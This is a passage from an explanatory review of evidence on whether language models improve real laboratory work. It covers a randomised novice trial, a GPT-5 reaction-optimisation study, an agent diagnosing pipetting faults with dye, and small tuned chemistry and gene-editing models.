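Nearly all the evidence so far comes from written questions, recorded data and simulated laboratories. Researchers want to know whether following a model's advice leads to a working experiment. They have to describe the problem, recognise good advice, carry it out and report the result, and any of these steps can go wrong. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a 2026 report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory. The tests may have contributed to high expectations. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built on figures from published papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary lab work.

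### A trial with novices

The largest direct test is a randomised trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in summer 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Earlier bench studies, such as the Los Alamos pilot in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), were small or short. The Active Site trial enrolled 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Each had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The others had only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

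Participants received a goal for each of five basic molecular biology tasks and an inventory that mixed the right materials with irrelevant ones, but no protocol or help from staff. They could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

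| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Joining pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

None of these differences was statistically significant among all 153 participants, though the one for growing cells came close. Model users also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. Because the numbers were small, Hong and colleagues later fitted one statistical model to all five tasks. They estimated that access to the language models made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The best guess is therefore a modest benefit, but the data also fit slight harm or a success rate more than twice as high.

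So few people completed the core tasks that the trial was too small to settle the matter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40% on those tasks. At the rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Experts had expected much more from the models. Before the results came out, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecast for the model group was 27%, and the virologists' median was 40%. Test scores gave them some reason for optimism. METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities, notes that OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties.

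### Unskilled hands or wrong advice

The models may have given good advice that novices couldn't carry out. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, which fits Collins's point that some know-how has to be shown. Only 60% of the model group ever uploaded an image for the models to read. But people who uploaded more images, or used the models more, were no more likely to succeed at growing cells.

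Poor manual technique was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the notebooks and model conversations for the DNA-joining task. Before starting at the bench, participants had to choose a suitable method and the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. A model could in principle have worked this out from the sequences. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 model users who ordered materials ordered the right ones, but many of them had ordered several pieces and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 used the right pieces, 29 of those also used the right method, and 12 succeeded.

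Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 12 succeeded and 17 failed. That is a 41% success rate, about twice the 21% from the original count (12 of 56). At that rate, about 25 of all 60 people would have succeeded if everyone had had a workable plan. This estimate is probably too high, because people who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench.

The wrong choices were failures of troubleshooting as well as planning. Participants could send finished DNA for sequencing and have the result within a day, and they had weeks to try again, but 27 still used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, though some may never have made anything worth sequencing. A novice whose reaction fails will naturally repeat it more carefully, which doesn't help if the ingredients are wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and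 that the 2025 models did much worse on badly written questions.

Users can also fail to benefit from what a model knows. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group. The task involved no hands-on work, so the loss came from the exchange between person and model.

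Novices seem to gain more from models on computer-based biology tests than at the bench. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured the computer-based gain with eight sets of tasks, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The paper reports that novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models, according to Thinking A.I.des' *Novice Uplift?*, although novices with models still got only about 17% right. The tasks and participants differed from those in the Active Site trial, so the two multiples aren't directly comparable. But anyone who had seen only the computer-based result would probably have expected too much at the bench.

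### Scientists improving a working reaction

A large model's suggestions led to a bigger improvement when scientists carried them out. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes a study with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, in which GPT-5 proposed changes to a standard reaction for joining two pieces of DNA. In each round, it suggested 8 to 10 versions. Scientists ran them, put the DNA into bacteria and counted the colonies that grew. The best results went into the next round's prompt, and the scientists added no ideas of their own. In a separate single round, GPT-5 proposed 13 ways of getting the DNA into the bacteria.

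The best combination gave 79 times as many correct clones from the same amount of DNA. Most of the improvement came from the single round, where concentrating the bacteria before adding the DNA raised the yield 36-fold. Testing 44 versions of the joining reaction over five rounds raised it only 2.6-fold, so learning from repeated results, the part of the study most like troubleshooting, contributed less. OpenAI says the fixed prompts kept the model exploring new ideas when it could have been refining good ones.

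The scientists measured each version only once at first, which makes lucky results likely. If none of the 44 versions were better than the original, and single measurements typically varied by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, the best of the 44 would still look about twice as good as the original. When the scientists retested the top eight, many of the gains shrank. They then ran the final candidates three times independently and sequenced the clones. They also tested the winning reaction's two added proteins separately, and with either one alone the reaction did worse than the original.

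The GPT-5 experiment is good evidence that a large model can improve laboratory work, though Miles Wang of OpenAI cautions in Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* that it is "not a foundational breakthrough". It is weaker evidence that a model can diagnose a failed experiment, because the reaction already worked and any change that produced more colonies counted as a success, whether or not anyone knew why it helped. A failed reaction may produce no colonies. If ten new versions also produce none, the counts don't show which came closest, so the model has to use controls to find the cause.

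### Finding a fault with dye and water

*Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, comes closer to diagnosis. The researchers connected an agent to a pipetting robot through software called VERID. The software tracks what every container holds, simulates each step before the robot performs it, and records the run on video. The agent ran on a preview version of Gemini 4 Argon, a large general model. All the experiments used food dye and water, which are cheap and give quick, precise readings.

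In one experiment, the agent was supposed to halve the concentration of dye at each step, but it fell by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. The agent blamed poor mixing, which was nearly right. A human operator found the cause by watching video taken through the side of the plate. The pipette tips were at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye collected, and some were pressed against the floor and partly blocked. Raising the tips by 1.5 millimetres and mixing over the full depth of the wells increased the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

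In another experiment, the agent found the cause itself. The robot has eight pipetting channels, but eight tips didn't fit into the trough of dye, so the agent used only channels 1 to 7 to mix it. Readings from channel 8 were then 28% to 47% lower than the rest. The obvious explanation was that channel 8 delivered too little liquid, but mixing could also have coated the other seven tips with dye that later washed off into the wells. The agent designed runs to tell these explanations apart.

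| Diagnostic run | If channel 8 is faulty | If mixing coats the tips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tips dry | Channel 8 low | All equal | All nearly equal |
| Mix with channels 1–7 | Channel 8 low | Channel 8 low | Channel 8 low by 27.7% |
| Mix with channels 2–8 | Channel 8 low | Channel 1 low | Channel 1 low by 28.6% |

Mixing with channels 1 to 7 again reproduced the problem, which both explanations predicted. The other two runs could distinguish between the explanations, and both ruled out a faulty channel. The coated tips were delivering about 41% too much dye, which made a correct reading look 29% too low by comparison. Repeating the original experiment would never have revealed this, because the error was the same every time.

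This is a good example of diagnosis by experiment, but the agent had advantages that are missing in most laboratory failures. It had a complete record of what the robot had done, and it could run the test on demand with a precise instrument. Delley and colleagues avoided biological complexity by using dye, which doesn't die, degrade or behave differently from day to day. They present these experiments as proofs of principle, so the success rate on new faults is unknown.

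More rounds of experiments didn't always help. In a third set of experiments, the agent had to identify the dyes in unknown mixtures from photographs. In one run, its error score rose from 247 to 307 over four rounds because it added concentrated dye that overloaded the camera. It recorded this lesson, and a new run that started with those notes reached an error of 58 on another set of mixtures. But the notes didn't help an agent that had to plan all its measurements in advance, whose error rose from 142 to 162. These are single runs on different mixtures, so some of the changes may be luck.

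### Why the results differ

The studies differ in almost everything that could affect how useful a model is.

| | Active Site trial | GPT-5 study | VERID diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who did the bench work | Novices | Scientists | A supervised robot |
| What the model received | Whatever the novice typed or uploaded | Colony counts compared with the original reaction | Precise readings and a full record |
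| Rounds | Unlimited attempts in eight weeks | Five, each taking a day or two | Two diagnostic runs |
| Success | A product that met a fixed standard | More clones than a working reaction gave | A cause that explained the readings |

Who runs an experiment can affect the result even when the instructions are the same. OpenAI and its partners also had a robot run the original reaction and an early GPT-5 version. The new version was 2.13 times as good as the original when the robot ran it and 2.39 times as good when people did, so both would have favored the new version. But the robot produced only about a tenth as many colonies as people did, so it might produce none in a laboratory where the reaction barely works.

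Test scores may also understate a model's practical ability when someone reports every error back to it, though the evidence here comes from only three experiments. *ABC-Bench* (2026) describes three real DNA-joining experiments in which a pipetting robot followed scripts that a language model had written. All three worked, a better result than the model had achieved in simulation. The model hadn't always checked its scripts in the simulator, but in the real experiments people showed it each error message until the script ran, and it usually corrected the error at the first attempt.

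The novices in the Active Site trial had no reliable feedback of this kind. A bad script produces an error message that identifies the problem, but when cells are dying, someone has to notice that they look wrong and tell the model. This probably explains much of why models have helped skilled people more than novices. Unlike the Active Site trial, though, the GPT-5 and VERID studies had no control group, so they don't show how much of the work the same people could have done without a model.

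### Small tuned models at the bench

Researchers have used small tuned models in real experiments, but not to diagnose failures. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis*, built Chemma by training a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters on 1.28 million questions and answers about chemical reactions. Chemists used it to find good conditions for a previously unreported reaction. They tried the conditions Chemma suggested, and the researchers trained the model further on the results. Within 15 runs they had found a suitable solvent and ligand (a molecule that adjusts how the catalyst behaves), and the reaction gave a yield of 67%.

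Chemma shows that a small specialist can contribute to real laboratory work and adapt to the results. Retraining after each round is also much easier with a small local model than with a large commercial one. But the task, as in the GPT-5 study, was optimisation, with a yield to guide each step. It took 15 runs, and we don't know how many the chemists would have needed without the model.

Two junior researchers who were new to gene editing planned and carried out experiments with CRISPR-GPT, which combines Qu and colleagues' tuned 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o. One disabled four genes with an efficiency of about 80% each. Both researchers succeeded at the first attempt, so there was little to troubleshoot, and nobody measured how much the small model contributed to these experiments.

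For small models in general, the Active Site trial is mainly a reason to be cautious about test scores. Its participants had models that beat most virologists on written troubleshooting questions, but the benefit was modest at best. We can't assume that a small specialist model with a lower score would help more, and even one that outscored o3 would have shown only that it can answer the questions.

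The trial doesn't set a limit on what newer models of any size can do. METR notes that four new frontier models came out during the trial, and the reanalysis found that some of the most damaging errors have since disappeared. If a small model released in late 2026 gives better advice than the large models of mid-2025, it could help novices more. Forecasters who had seen the trial's result expected only 7% of model users to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat, but most of them had been wrong about the original trial.

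The trial's results also apply more to assessing the risks of open models than to laboratories that want a local assistant. People who assess those risks worry about novices working alone, and the trial tested such novices. Laboratory staff can already pipette and would question a strange suggestion. The GPT-5 and VERID studies are more relevant to them, though both used large models.

A bench test of small models could take less than eight weeks. Staff could prepare PCR reactions with hidden physical faults, such as degraded template or weakened enzyme, and ask students to find them. Each student would be assigned a small domain-tuned model, its untuned base model, a large general-purpose model or no model. A diagnosis would count only if the student confirmed it with a control. Distinguishing a 40% success rate from a 60% one would require about 95 diagnoses per group, or somewhat more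 if each student diagnosed several faults.
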